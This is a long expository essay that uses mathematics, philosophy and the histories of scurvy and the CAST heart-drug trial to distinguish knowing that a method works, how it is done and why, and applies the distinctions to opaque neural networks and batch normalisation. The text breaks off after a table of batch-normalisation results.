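# Knowing that it works, how it is done and why: four kinds of knowledge and AI systems that give no explanation

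## Four kinds of knowledge

Knowing a method can mean several things. A baker may know from experience that dough rises in a warm kitchen, and may know how to mix, knead and shape it, without knowing that yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide and that the gas lifts the dough. A food chemist may understand fermentation and still bake a bad loaf. Philosophers have drawn such distinctions since antiquity. Artificial intelligence has made them a practical matter, because many AI systems give useful answers that nobody, including the engineers who built them, can explain.

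*Empirical knowledge* is knowing that something works, from trials, tests or a record of use. *Procedural knowledge* is knowing the steps by which a person or machine does something. *Mechanistic knowledge* is knowing why something works, which means knowing the parts and causes that produce the result well enough to say what would happen if they changed. *Formal knowledge* is knowing from a proof that a precisely stated claim follows from stated assumptions.

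The grouping combines a Greek distinction between a fact and the reason for it, a twentieth-century distinction between skill and information, recent work on mechanisms in the philosophy of science, and the mathematical notion of proof. It is a working classification, not an established theory, and some of its boundaries are disputed.

### One theorem, known in four ways

The first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, the first two give 1 + 3 = 4, or 2², the first three give 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, or 3², and the first four give 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, or 4².

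Someone with a pocket calculator can check the first hundred cases in an afternoon, and a computer can check many millions. These checks give empirical knowledge, which mathematicians use when deciding which conjectures deserve effort. But a pattern that holds in every case checked can still fail in a later one. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

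Procedural knowledge here is knowing how to carry out the adding routine. The routine starts with a total of 0 and the odd number 1. Each round adds the odd number to the total, then raises the odd number by 2, and the routine stops after n additions. After four rounds the total is 16. A child can do this correctly without noticing anything special about the totals 1, 4, 9 and 16. Multiplying n by n is a different routine that gives the same totals.

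The totals are squares because each odd number is the number of dots needed to enlarge one square into the next. Three dots placed in an L around a single dot make a square of side 2, and five more in a larger L make a square of side 3. Enlarging a square of side k takes k dots along one edge, k along the next and one in the corner, which makes 2k + 1, the next odd number in the series. Someone who sees this can answer questions that the checked cases leave open. If each of the n terms were one larger, so that the sum ran 2 + 4 + 6 and so on, the extra dots would fill one more column and the total would be n² + n, which for three terms is 9 + 3 = 12. If the series started at 3 instead of 1, the total would be one less than a square, as in 3 + 5 + 7 = 15.

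The formal version is a proof by induction. For n = 1, the claim is that 1 = 1², which is true. If the claim holds for some number k, then 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k². Adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, to both sides makes the right-hand side k² + 2k + 1, which is (k + 1)², so the claim also holds for k + 1. Given the ordinary rules of arithmetic and the principle of induction, it therefore holds for every whole number from 1 up. A person or a proof-checking program can confirm each line by algebra, without picturing any dots.

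The word "mechanistic" applies to the dots only by analogy, because no event makes 16 a square number and nobody can alter the number 7 to see what happens. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats mechanistic explanation as causal and notes that some philosophers, including Marc Lange, also posit distinctively mathematical explanations. The explanation of the dots resembles a causal one in that it lets us say how the result would differ if the set-up were different.

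Philosophers also disagree about whether the induction proof explains anything. Lange argued in 2009 that such proofs generally do not. If the usual proof explained the theorem, the case n = 1 would help to explain the case n = 5, since the proof starts at 1 and reaches 5. But an equally valid proof starts at 5 and works both upwards and downwards, and by the same reasoning the case n = 5 would help to explain n = 1. Explanations cannot be circular, so Lange concluded that neither proof explains the theorem. Alan Baker replied that the two proofs are not on a par, and starting at 5 does look arbitrary. The question is especially hard to settle for the theorem about odd numbers, because the picture and the proof rest on the same equation, k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)², so whether a reader learns why the theorem is true, or only that it is, depends on whether they see the L in the equation.

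### Where the distinctions come from

The oldest source is a passage about medicine in *Metaphysics*, where Aristotle separates experience from art, by which he means a craft together with its theory. A healer has experience if he remembers that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and others when they had a certain disease. Art begins with a judgement about a class, for instance that the remedy helps all bilious people with a burning fever. Aristotle says that in practice experience is no worse than art and often better, because physicians treat individuals, and a theorist who misjudges the individual will often fail to cure him. He still ranks art higher because people with experience know only that something is so, while people with art know why.

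The experienced healer in that passage has both empirical and procedural knowledge, because he knows that the remedy works and how to give it. But a judgement about a class of patients doesn't by itself explain the cause. A modern drug trial, for example, can show that a pill helps most patients with a given condition without showing how it does so.

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle distinguishes deductions that establish a fact from deductions that also explain it. His first example is that what does not twinkle is near, the planets do not twinkle, and so the planets are near. This deduction is valid, but it establishes only the fact, since a failure to twinkle does not bring a planet close. The reverse deduction is that what is near does not twinkle, the planets are near, and so they do not twinkle. It gives the reason why, because nearness is the cause. Similarly, the moon's phases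 prove that it is a sphere, but it has those phases because it is a sphere. A valid proof therefore does not guarantee an explanation. Aristotle also gives an example of a mathematical reason for a bodily fact. The physician knows that circular wounds heal more slowly, and the geometer knows why, presumably because a circle has the least edge for its area and wounds close from the edge.

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, drew the line between skill and information in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He opposed what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing truths about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, he thought that no list of truths could make a stupid player clever, and that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". Gillies (2024) collects some of Ryle's cases in *Deep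 Learning and Knowledge*. A wit makes good jokes but cannot give anyone a recipe for them. A boy learns chess by reciting the rules, soon follows them without thinking, and may eventually lose the ability to state them. Gillies adds that AI researchers met the same obstacle in the 1970s when they tried to build expert systems, programs that apply rules elicited from human specialists, because the specialists very often could not say what rules they used.

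The modern source for knowledge of why is a body of work on mechanisms. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed in 2000 that a mechanism consists of entities and activities, organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. The parts of a clock are organised in this way because they have to sit and move in the right relation to each other, whereas the grains in a heap of sand can change places without changing its weight. People can predict something without knowing its mechanism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the stock examples of a flagpole and a barometer. Anyone can calculate the flagpole's height from its shadow, although the shadow does not explain the height, and a fall in the barometer lets people predict a storm but does not help cause it. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) supplies the test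 that goes with mechanistic knowledge, which is that an explanation should let people answer questions about what would have been different if conditions had been different. For example, someone who knows why storms come knows that fixing the barometer's needle in place will not prevent one.

Chris Anderson claimed in a 2008 article, *The End of Theory*, that with enough data, correlation would be enough without knowledge of causes. Gillies responds with the example of heavy drinking, which correlates strongly with lung cancer, almost certainly because heavy drinkers tend to be heavy smokers. The correlation helps predict who will fall ill, but it is a poor guide to prevention, since a smoker who stops drinking but keeps smoking hardly lowers the risk.

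Writers in the online rationality community, who discuss how to reason and decide well, have arrived at similar divisions. *Types of Knowledge* (Van Nostrand, 2020) defines engineering knowledge as whatever a person can repeat with reasonably consistent results, such as driving without a crash, baking from a memorised recipe, washing one's hands to prevent childbed fever, or knowing an antidepressant's average side effects. Scientific knowledge allows predictions about a new thing, or about an old thing in a new environment. A gunner with engineering knowledge can say how far a ball of a certain weight and speed will go, but putting a rocket into orbit at the first attempt takes a model of gravity. The label is unfair to engineers, who use theory all the time, and the category mixes empirical with procedural items. But Van Nostrand is right to consider effort, because engineering knowledge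 takes much less of it to acquire and maintain, and is enough most of the time.

The same community speaks of "gears-level" models. A writer who signs as Valentine introduced the image in 2017. It shows a row of gears behind a cover, with only the two end gears visible. Someone can learn which way the right gear turns by turning the left one a few times. If they can also see the gears in between, they can work out the direction, and would suspect a fault if the right gear turned the other way. One of Valentine's tests is whether somebody who forgot one piece of a model could recover it from the rest. The picture of the dots passes this test, because anyone unsure whether 7 or 9 comes fourth can count the dots in the fourth L. John Wentworth later compared such models to capital investments, because they take more effort at the start than a rule of thumb but make up for it when conditions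 change.

### Is knowing how a form of knowing that?

Ryle's main argument for distinguishing knowing how from knowing that is a regress. If knowing how to do something consisted in knowing a proposition, and using a proposition required first contemplating it, then contemplating, which is also something people do, would require its own know-how. That would mean contemplating another proposition, and so on without end, so nobody would ever act.

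Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked this argument in 2001. They borrowed an example from Carl Ginet, in which a person leaving a room turns the doorknob, and so uses the knowledge that this opens the door, without contemplating anything. They also argued that some of the things people do don't require know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose knows how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips doesn't show that knowledge. If only intentional actions require know-how, and a proposition can come to mind unintentionally, the regress stops.

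Their positive argument comes from grammar. In both "Mary knows how to play the piano" and "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", a question follows the verb. On the standard theory in linguistics, knowing where to find the newspaper is knowing a proposition that answers the question. By the same reasoning, Mary knows how to play the piano if there is some way of playing that she knows she herself could use. One way is enough, just as one recipe is enough for knowing how to make pasta.

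This condition seems too easy to satisfy. Suppose an instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner that they could swim that way too. The learner now knows that this is a way to swim, but would still sink. Stanley and Williamson respond that the learner has to know the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means thinking of the way of swimming as someone who can carry it out would. Critics find the notion obscure, or suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Carlotta Pavese's attempt to defend it by comparison with computer programs. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a system can already execute, so anyone who represents a task that way has the ability to perform it.

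Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, gives the fullest reply to Stanley and Williamson's examples. They imagined a master pianist who loses both arms. They argued that she still knows how to play but cannot play, so knowing how is not an ability. Noë answers that losing her arms is, for this purpose, like losing her piano. She keeps the ability for a time but lacks a condition for using it. As the years pass and her brain reorganises itself after the amputation, it becomes less and less plausible that she still knows how to play. Their other example is a ski instructor who teaches jumps that she cannot do. Noë says that she may know how one jumps without knowing how to jump, and he grants that knowing how one jumps is a matter of knowing propositions.

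The grammatical argument is also weaker outside English. French speakers say "Marie sait nager", literally "Marie knows to swim", with no question word, and Russian has a verb for practical know-how that takes no question. Defenders have answers, and the dispute is open. Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, themselves stress that knowledge of facts often depends on skill, as when a taster knows by tasting that a wine is a Bordeaux.

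Noë's distinction largely settles the matter for knowledge about machines. People who know a machine's procedure usually know how the machine does the job, as a series of steps that somebody could write down, and both camps agree that this is knowledge of facts. The fourfold classification also doesn't depend on which camp is right. If Stanley and Williamson are right, procedural knowledge is knowledge of facts that answer "how?". The facts that answer "does it work?" or "why does it work?" are different, and a person can know some of these facts without knowing the rest.

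### Being told why

The grammatical argument applies to knowing why, since "knows why" takes a question too. On that analysis, to know why the odd numbers add up to squares is to know a proposition that answers the question, and people can pass propositions on. If a teacher says that each odd number is the border that turns one square into the next, and a pupil believes her, the pupil then knows why.

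Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, can accept this much and still deny that the pupil understands why. On her account, understanding is a set of abilities: to follow someone else's explanation, to put it in one's own words, to draw the conclusion from the reason, and to do the same in a similar but not identical case. If the pupil can only repeat the sentence about borders when asked about 2 + 4 + 6 + 8, he knows why on the teacher's word but does not understand. He is in much the same position as the learner at the poolside.

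Mechanistic knowledge requires what Hills calls understanding, because it includes the ability to say what would happen if the parts changed. People may still be able to teach it. Aristotle took the ability to teach as a sign of knowing the cause, and thought that people with mere experience could not teach. This seems partly right, since a reason is easier to put into words than a knack. But telling a pupil the reason does not ensure that he understands it. A teacher could give him the answers for even numbers, for a series that starts at 3, and for any other variation she thought of, and a pupil with a good memory could recite them all. His answer to a variation she had not thought of would show whether he had grasped the reason.

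### Neural networks and their two procedures

A neural network, the technology behind most current AI, is a mathematical function that contains a great many adjustable numbers. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets out the standard form. A photograph of 28 by 28 pixels, for instance, enters as a list of 784 numbers, and a layer of units transforms the list. Each unit multiplies every number that it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products, adds a constant, and applies a simple further function to the sum. The commonest one leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer gives the answer, perhaps a probability that the photograph shows a cat. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the whole operation is

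x → max(0, Wx + b).

A unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and the constant 4 turns the inputs 2 and 3 into 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. For the inputs 2 and 6, the sum is 1 − 6 + 4 = −1, so the unit outputs 0. A network does the same kind of arithmetic with many more weights. A layer of 100 units that takes in the small photograph has 78,400 weights, and large networks have billions.

A program sets these weights in *training*. It runs the network on examples that come with the right answers, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Because a network with enough weights can store its examples, developers keep back a *test set* of examples not used in training and count how often the finished network gets those right. Freeborn cites a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on examples with random labels, and the networks fitted them perfectly.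 The same kind of network did well on new examples when the labels were real. A network can therefore score perfectly on its training data even when the data contain no pattern.

A score on a test set is empirical knowledge, a record of a system's successes and failures under known conditions. Reliabilists, who hold that a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer cannot explain the process, will give this record considerable weight. But it is evidence only about conditions like those of the test. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. Leibniz described a case around 1700, which Gillies discusses. Every people known to the ancients had seen day and night alternate within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to expect this everywhere, as a visit to Nova Zembla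 in the Arctic later showed. More data of the same sort would not have helped them, because almost nobody lived where the rule fails. A theory of how the Earth turns does help, because people can use it to predict where the exceptions are.

The usual definition of opacity comes from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who studied computer simulation. In a 2009 paper, he called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether and why to accept its result. The process is essentially opaque if that person, given human nature, could not come to know them all. Opacity therefore depends on the person, the time and what counts as relevant. If the relevant elements are the multiplications, an engineer who has the weights can list every one, and the only obstacle is how many there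 are. If they include the reasons why those multiplications identify cats, the engineer may know none of them. The missing reasons make a trained network an *opaque system*, one whose results people cannot trace to reasons they can grasp, even if they can inspect every step.

People who say they know how a network works may mean either of two procedures, both of which a developer can know completely. One is the training recipe, which specifies which examples to use, how to measure the error, how to adjust the weights and when to stop. The other is the arithmetic that the finished network performs on an input.

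The recipe explains only roughly where the weights came from, because the training process is itself opaque, and it explains little about what the weights do. Much the same recipe produces a network that recognises cats or one that recognises tumours, depending on the examples. A person could follow it exactly, get an excellent test score, and still not know which features of the photographs the score depends on.

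The arithmetic is a harder case because it seems to satisfy the definition of mechanistic knowledge. Anyone with the weights can change a pixel or a weight, run the calculation again and report what happens. But the same is true of the adding routine. Given 2, 4 and 6 instead of odd numbers, it returns 12; given 2, 4, 6 and 8, it returns 20. Its user can settle every such question one at a time and may still not see that the totals are n² + n, let alone why. A network also leaves a gap between the calculation and the world. The multiplications determine what number comes out for a photograph taken at night, but whether that number is right depends on cats and darkness as well as on the weights, and a list of multiplications does not show how these are connected. Freeborn describes the arithmetic geometrically. A network of this type divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions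 and applies one simple linear formula within each. In principle, someone could write out every region with its formula. That description would be exact and complete, but it would not explain why the regions, taken together, follow the outline of anything real.

One can also prove facts about a network without knowing what any of its units is for. For example, the small unit with weights 0.5 and −1 provably gives a number between 3 and 4.5 for any two inputs between 0 and 1. One can prove similar bounds for whole networks.

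Gillies concludes that deep networks produce know-how but, because they are opaque, generally do not produce "knowledge with a rationale", by which he means knowledge that a theory explains and, where necessary, corrects. Freeborn thinks networks often do capture real regularities in their subject, though in fragments and in terms that do not match the subject's natural variables. The two positions are compatible, because a network may contain regularities that no person has yet found in it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for these regularities by trying to find the computations inside a trained network that produce its behaviour. A useful finding would be that certain units respond to pointed ears and that the answer "cat" depends on those units. Anyone who knew this could predict, before running the network, that it would have trouble with a cat whose hat covers its ears.

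## Scurvy and heart-rhythm drugs

Physicians relied on treatments they could not explain long before neural networks existed. In the early nineteenth century the Royal Navy had a remedy for scurvy that worked extremely well, but nobody knew which ingredient was responsible. In the 1980s American cardiologists had a detailed account of why certain drugs should save lives, but no trial showing that they did. In both cases patients suffered because of what physicians did not know.

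### Lemons before vitamins

Scurvy starts with tiredness and weak knees. Spots appear on the skin, the gums rot, and a patient whose diet does not change eventually dies. The cause is a lack of vitamin C, which people get mainly from fresh fruit and vegetables. Sailors living on biscuit and salt meat got hardly any. In a commentary for the James Lind Library, Ulrich Tröhler (2003) reports that scurvy killed at least 380 of the 510 men on one ship of George Anson's voyage round the world in the 1740s. The popular claim that it killed a million British seamen in the eighteenth century is less credible. The James Lind Library's *Who was James Lind?* quotes the naval historian N. A. M. Rodger, who calculated that a million is about twice the number of men who served.

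In the usual retelling, the naval surgeon James Lind discovered in 1747 that citrus fruit cures scurvy. In fact the remedy was well over a century old. Lloyd (1963), in *The Conquest of Scurvy*, quotes the East India Company surgeon John Woodall, who in 1617 called lemon juice "a precious medicine and well tried". Lind's contribution was a fair comparison. As Lind tells it in *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753), he chose twelve scurvy patients aboard HMS Salisbury, with cases as similar as he could find, lodged them together and gave them the same basic diet. He then treated them in pairs:

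- a quart of cider a day;
- 25 drops of elixir of vitriol, which is dilute sulphuric acid, three times a day;
- two spoonfuls of vinegar three times a day;
- about half a pint of sea-water a day;
- a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients three times a day;
- two oranges and a lemon a day.

The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the two men who ate it was fit for duty, and the other soon recovered well enough to nurse the rest.

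Lind does not mention drawing lots, and he gave the sea-water to two of the worst cases, yet many writers call his experiment the first randomised controlled trial, as does *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*. Sutton (2003), in *Putrid gums and 'Dead Men's Cloaths'*, found that the ship's weekly roll-call lists at most one or two men as sick during the whole voyage, although Lind had perhaps thirty or forty scurvy patients to choose from. Sutton suspects that the Navy did not count scurvy as sickness, which is plausible but a guess.

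So Lind had some empirical knowledge, from two men, that citrus worked better than five other remedies, but he knew much less about why. BBVA OpenMind's *James Lind and Scurvy* says he was testing a theory that acids prevent the body from putrefying, and four of his six treatments were acidic. According to Tröhler, though, Lind gave no reason for his choice of treatments.

Lind assumed that the fruit would still cure scurvy after cooking. Since oranges and lemons spoil, he recommended an extract called a "rob", made by straining the juice, keeping it just below boiling for several hours until it thickened into a syrup, and bottling it. The syrup from twelve dozen fruits would fit in a quart bottle, and Lind expected it to preserve both "the acid, and virtues" for years. It did keep the acid. Lind's procedural knowledge was complete, in that anyone could follow the recipe, but the heat destroyed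 much of the vitamin, and surgeons who tried the rob saw no benefit.

The Navy took 42 years to adopt lemon juice. Later writers have treated the delay as a scandal, though Tröhler is more forgiving. The naval medical board received a great many proposals, and Lind himself recommended several useless vegetables along with the useless rob. James Cook added to the confusion. He lost nobody to scurvy on his voyage of 1772–1775, but he had used several measures at once: fresh vegetables wherever he landed, sauerkraut, the rob, and malt for brewing a drink called wort. Cook credited the wort and had a low opinion of the rob, and the Navy followed his advice. His record was excellent evidence for the combination, but it showed almost nothing about which of the measures worked.

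The Navy eventually adopted lemon juice because of its results. *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (Chick, 1953) describes a 23-week voyage to Madras in 1794 on which every seaman drank lemon juice daily and none got scurvy. In 1795 the Admiralty made it a regular issue, and the ration became an ounce a day, starting after two weeks at sea. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 but only two from 1806 to 1810. The Navy now knew that lemon juice worked and how to use it, and had far better evidence than Lind's.

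### From lemons to limes

Around 1860 the Admiralty replaced the juice of Mediterranean lemons with that of West Indian limes. People already used the name "lime juice" for both. Limes are also sour, so anyone who believed that the acid prevented scurvy had no reason to object. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (Chick and Smith, 1918) later showed that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and that the preserved lime juice tested gave no protection. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a small daily dose of fresh lime juice and recovered on the same dose of lemon juice.

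Chick and Smith add that people on a defective diet can take four to eight months to develop scurvy. A crew that reached port sooner could stay healthy on worthless juice, and the officers would count the voyage as another success for the juice. An Arctic winter was a much harder test. In 1875 George Nares led two ships towards the North Pole with a good supply of lime juice, and scurvy had struck badly by the end of the first winter. A ship that left in 1850 to search the Arctic for the lost explorer John Franklin carried lemon juice and stayed almost free of scurvy for two years.

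The Admiralty appointed a committee to explain the outbreak. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, Lyon Playfair told the House of Commons in June 1877 that the committee had found the sledging parties fell ill because their provisions contained no lime juice. Nares rejected this, and according to Freeze Frame, an online archive of polar history, diaries show that the sledges did carry it. The archive attributes the illness to manufacturers processing the juice in large copper pans, which destroyed its vitamin C. That fits with the poor performance of limes, since their juice has less vitamin C to lose. But the committee could not have considered either explanation. It assumed that lime juice prevented scurvy, so it looked for men who had not had any.

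As confidence in the juice fell, some doctors blamed scurvy on bacteria and others on tainted meat. There was evidence for the meat theory. On an expedition to Franz Josef Land in 1894–1897, a sledging party that carried no lime juice but ate a lot of fresh bear meat stayed healthy, while men who stayed with the ship and ate canned and salted meat got scurvy despite a daily ration of lime juice. The observation was accurate, but tainted meat was not the cause. Fresh meat contains some vitamin C, which the preserved meat had lost. The organisers of the British Antarctic expeditions of 1901 and 1910 nevertheless chose their provisions according to the tainted-meat theory. Chick had little doubt that Captain Scott and his companions had scurvy when they died.

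Replacing lemon juice with lime juice did harm, though it looked harmless, and nobody could tell without knowing how the juice prevented scurvy. The two juices differ in species, colour, price, origin and method of preparation. Someone who knows that a fragile substance in the juice prevents scurvy will ask how much of it each fruit contains and whether heat or copper destroys it. The Admiralty knew only that "lime juice" worked, and that name now referred to a different juice.

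### Guinea pigs and vitamin C

The Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich published the decisive experiments in 1907 and 1912. Their government had asked for help with ship beriberi, a disease that kept breaking out among Norwegian sailors. When they fed guinea pigs only cereals, the animals lost weight, bled, and developed loose teeth and damaged bones, much as people with scurvy do. Fresh cabbage, carrots, cranberries and fruit juice prevented or cured the disease. Dried or long-cooked vegetables were much less effective. The choice of animal was lucky, because guinea pigs, like humans but unlike most animals, including rats, cannot make vitamin C.

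Holst and Frølich also found that the protective substance passed through a fine membrane, which suggested a small molecule, and that it survived better in acidic foods. These findings were the beginning of mechanistic knowledge. Nobody could yet name the substance, but researchers could predict that drying or prolonged heating would weaken a food's protection and test this in weeks, instead of waiting for a crew to fall ill.

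In 1928 Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated an acid from adrenal glands. In 1932 his group and Charles Glen King's group in Pittsburgh identified it as vitamin C. The body needs it to make sound collagen, the protein that holds skin, gums and blood vessels together, which explains why all three fail in scurvy. Copper speeds up the vitamin's reaction with oxygen, which explains the effect of the copper pans.

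In 1918, Chick and Smith showed that lime juice was inferior to lemon juice, fourteen years before anyone identified vitamin C. A rough idea of the cause and a quick animal test were enough to find the error, which complicates the moral that people usually draw from this history.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack then have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Such deaths often happen because the electrical rhythm of the ventricles breaks down, so that they quiver and stop pumping blood. Cardiologists reasoned that an extra beat could trigger this breakdown, so a drug that prevented extra beats would reduce deaths. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed extra beats very effectively.

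Evidence supported much of this. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites studies in which frequent extra beats predicted death regardless of how strongly the heart pumped. The American regulator had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythms, and for milder ones with symptoms when the physician judged the benefit worth the risk. Doctors also gave them to people whose extra beats caused no symptoms. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the drugs by April 1989, though nobody had shown that either drug reduced deaths among heart-attack survivors.

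The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this directly. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes 2,309 recruits, all survivors of a heart attack who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The investigators tried the drugs on everyone and kept only the 1,727 patients (75 per cent) whose extra beats a drug suppressed. They then randomly assigned them to the active drug or a placebo, without the patients or their doctors knowing which. The design favoured the drugs, because it left out everyone whose extra beats they had failed to suppress.

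In April 1989, after an average of ten months, the monitoring board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped giving both. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, published the final count:

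| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, but the investigators stopped that part early too because too many patients died in their first two weeks on it.

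Ordinary practice had not revealed the danger. According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), drug-company records of more than 3,000 earlier patients contained no sign of it. Without an untreated group for comparison, a death in someone with a damaged heart appears to be caused by the disease. Milder problems gave no warning either. In the trial, fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were equally common in both groups. A doctor who prescribed flecainide would see the extra beats disappear and the patient feel no worse.

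The theory may have failed in two places. Extra beats could be partly a sign of damaged muscle, in which case suppressing them would do little good. But that would only make the drugs useless, and they killed patients, so they must also have done harm. Echt and colleagues could not explain how. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, proposed that the drugs were dangerous when part of the heart again ran short of blood. This is plausible because both drugs slow the electrical wave that crosses the heart. Slowing it helps to suppress extra beats, but in muscle that is damaged or short of blood, a slow wave can circle back into tissue that has had time to recover, and keep circling.

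The cardiologists therefore mistook a partial mechanism for a complete one. They knew that these drugs sometimes made heart rhythms worse, a risk listed on the official labelling. But they could not work out from the physiology whether this harm would outweigh the benefit over ten months in a scarred heart. Beta blockers, an older class of drug, do help heart-attack survivors live longer, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats.

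The CAST investigators wrote in 1989 that they did not know whether the result applied to other kinds of patients. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too widely, avoiding flecainide in heart conditions that the trial had not covered.

### Empiricists and Rationalists

Greek physicians had already argued over whether a doctor needs to know causes. Galen, who practised in the second century and had teachers from both camps, described the dispute in a short textbook, *De sectis ad eos qui introducuntur* ("On the Sects for Beginners"). The Rationalists held that a physician must understand the nature of the body and the hidden causes of disease, and infer the treatment from them. The Empiricists relied on what they and earlier physicians had seen to work. Explore Galen's *Medical Sects* explains that they thought it irrelevant how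 a medicine worked. They also rejected dissection. Galen remarks that the two sects often prescribed the same treatment and disagreed only about how to justify it. He took something from each, and was harsher on a third sect, the Methodists, who reduced diseases to a few general conditions.

For new cases, the Empiricists allowed a "transition to the similar". A physician who had no quinces, for instance, might try medlars, another astringent fruit. Switching from lemons to limes was the same kind of transition. But the Empiricists considered a substitute only promising until someone had tried it. The Admiralty broke even this rule, since it put limes into general use without first comparing them with lemons.

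The modern version of the dispute is about evidence. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that researchers normally need two things to establish a causal claim in medicine: statistics showing that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect, and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. A correlation may come from a hidden common cause, as with heavy drinking and lung cancer, and evidence of a mechanism helps to rule that out. A real mechanism may also be outweighed by another that works against it, much as in CAST, and only counting outcomes will reveal this.

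Jeremy Howick, a philosopher who defends the priority of randomised trials, draws a different lesson from the same drugs. In *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011) he argues that chains of reasoning from mechanism to benefit usually have gaps, and that good comparative studies can establish that a treatment works without one. Aspirin is a familiar example. Doctors prescribed it for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and the case has since entered the debate about unexplained medical AI. Howick does accept reasoning from mechanisms as evidence when the chain has no serious gaps and allows for the body's complexity, but he thinks this is rare.

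Howick's argument is stronger on whether a treatment works. When Haslar's scurvy admissions fell from 1,457 in one year to two in five years, it would have been unreasonable to deny that lemon juice was responsible just because nobody could explain how. Defenders of the Russo–Williamson thesis reply that it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not a description of it. That makes the thesis easier to accept but much weaker, since by 1810 the best evidence that a mechanism existed was that lemon juice worked.

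Mechanisms matter more when doctors extend a result to a new product or a new group of patients. Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson objected in 2013 that researchers seldom understand a mechanism well enough to predict how it will behave elsewhere. The guinea-pig work shows why this objection is fair but not decisive. Holst, Frølich and their successors knew to worry about changes such as drying, heating and storage because they had the idea of a fragile substance, but they still needed the animals to find out how much each change mattered.

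## How neural networks are trained

Engineers who train neural networks often have methods that reliably work but only a disputed account of why, as the Navy did with lemon juice. Batch normalisation, which two Google researchers introduced in 2015, is a well-documented example because other researchers later tested the inventors' explanation.

A training program measures a network's error as a number called the *loss*. For each weight, it calculates a *gradient*, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and then moves the weight in the opposite direction. The *learning rate* scales the size of this change. If a weight has a gradient of 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the program lowers the weight by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Programs usually do this for a small group of examples at a time, called a *mini-batch*.

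### What batch normalisation computes

Suppose one unit in a network produces the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 for a mini-batch of four photographs. Batch normalisation subtracts their mean, 5, and divides by their standard deviation, about 2.24. The values become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network then multiplies them by a number γ and adds a number β, both of which the training program adjusts along with the weights. In symbols,

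y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the mini-batch and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With γ = 2.24 and β = 5 the original values come back, so the extra step does not restrict what the network can compute.

If all the weights feeding the unit double, its values become 4, 8, 12 and 16, but the normalised values stay the same. The result for one photograph also depends on the others in its mini-batch. A value of 6 becomes 0.45 alongside 2, 4 and 8, but −1.34 alongside 8, 10 and 12. After training, engineers replace the mini-batch's mean and variance with fixed averages, so that a photograph gets the same answer regardless of which others are processed with it.

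Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, tried the method on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories:

| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With other changes and 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With other changes and 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

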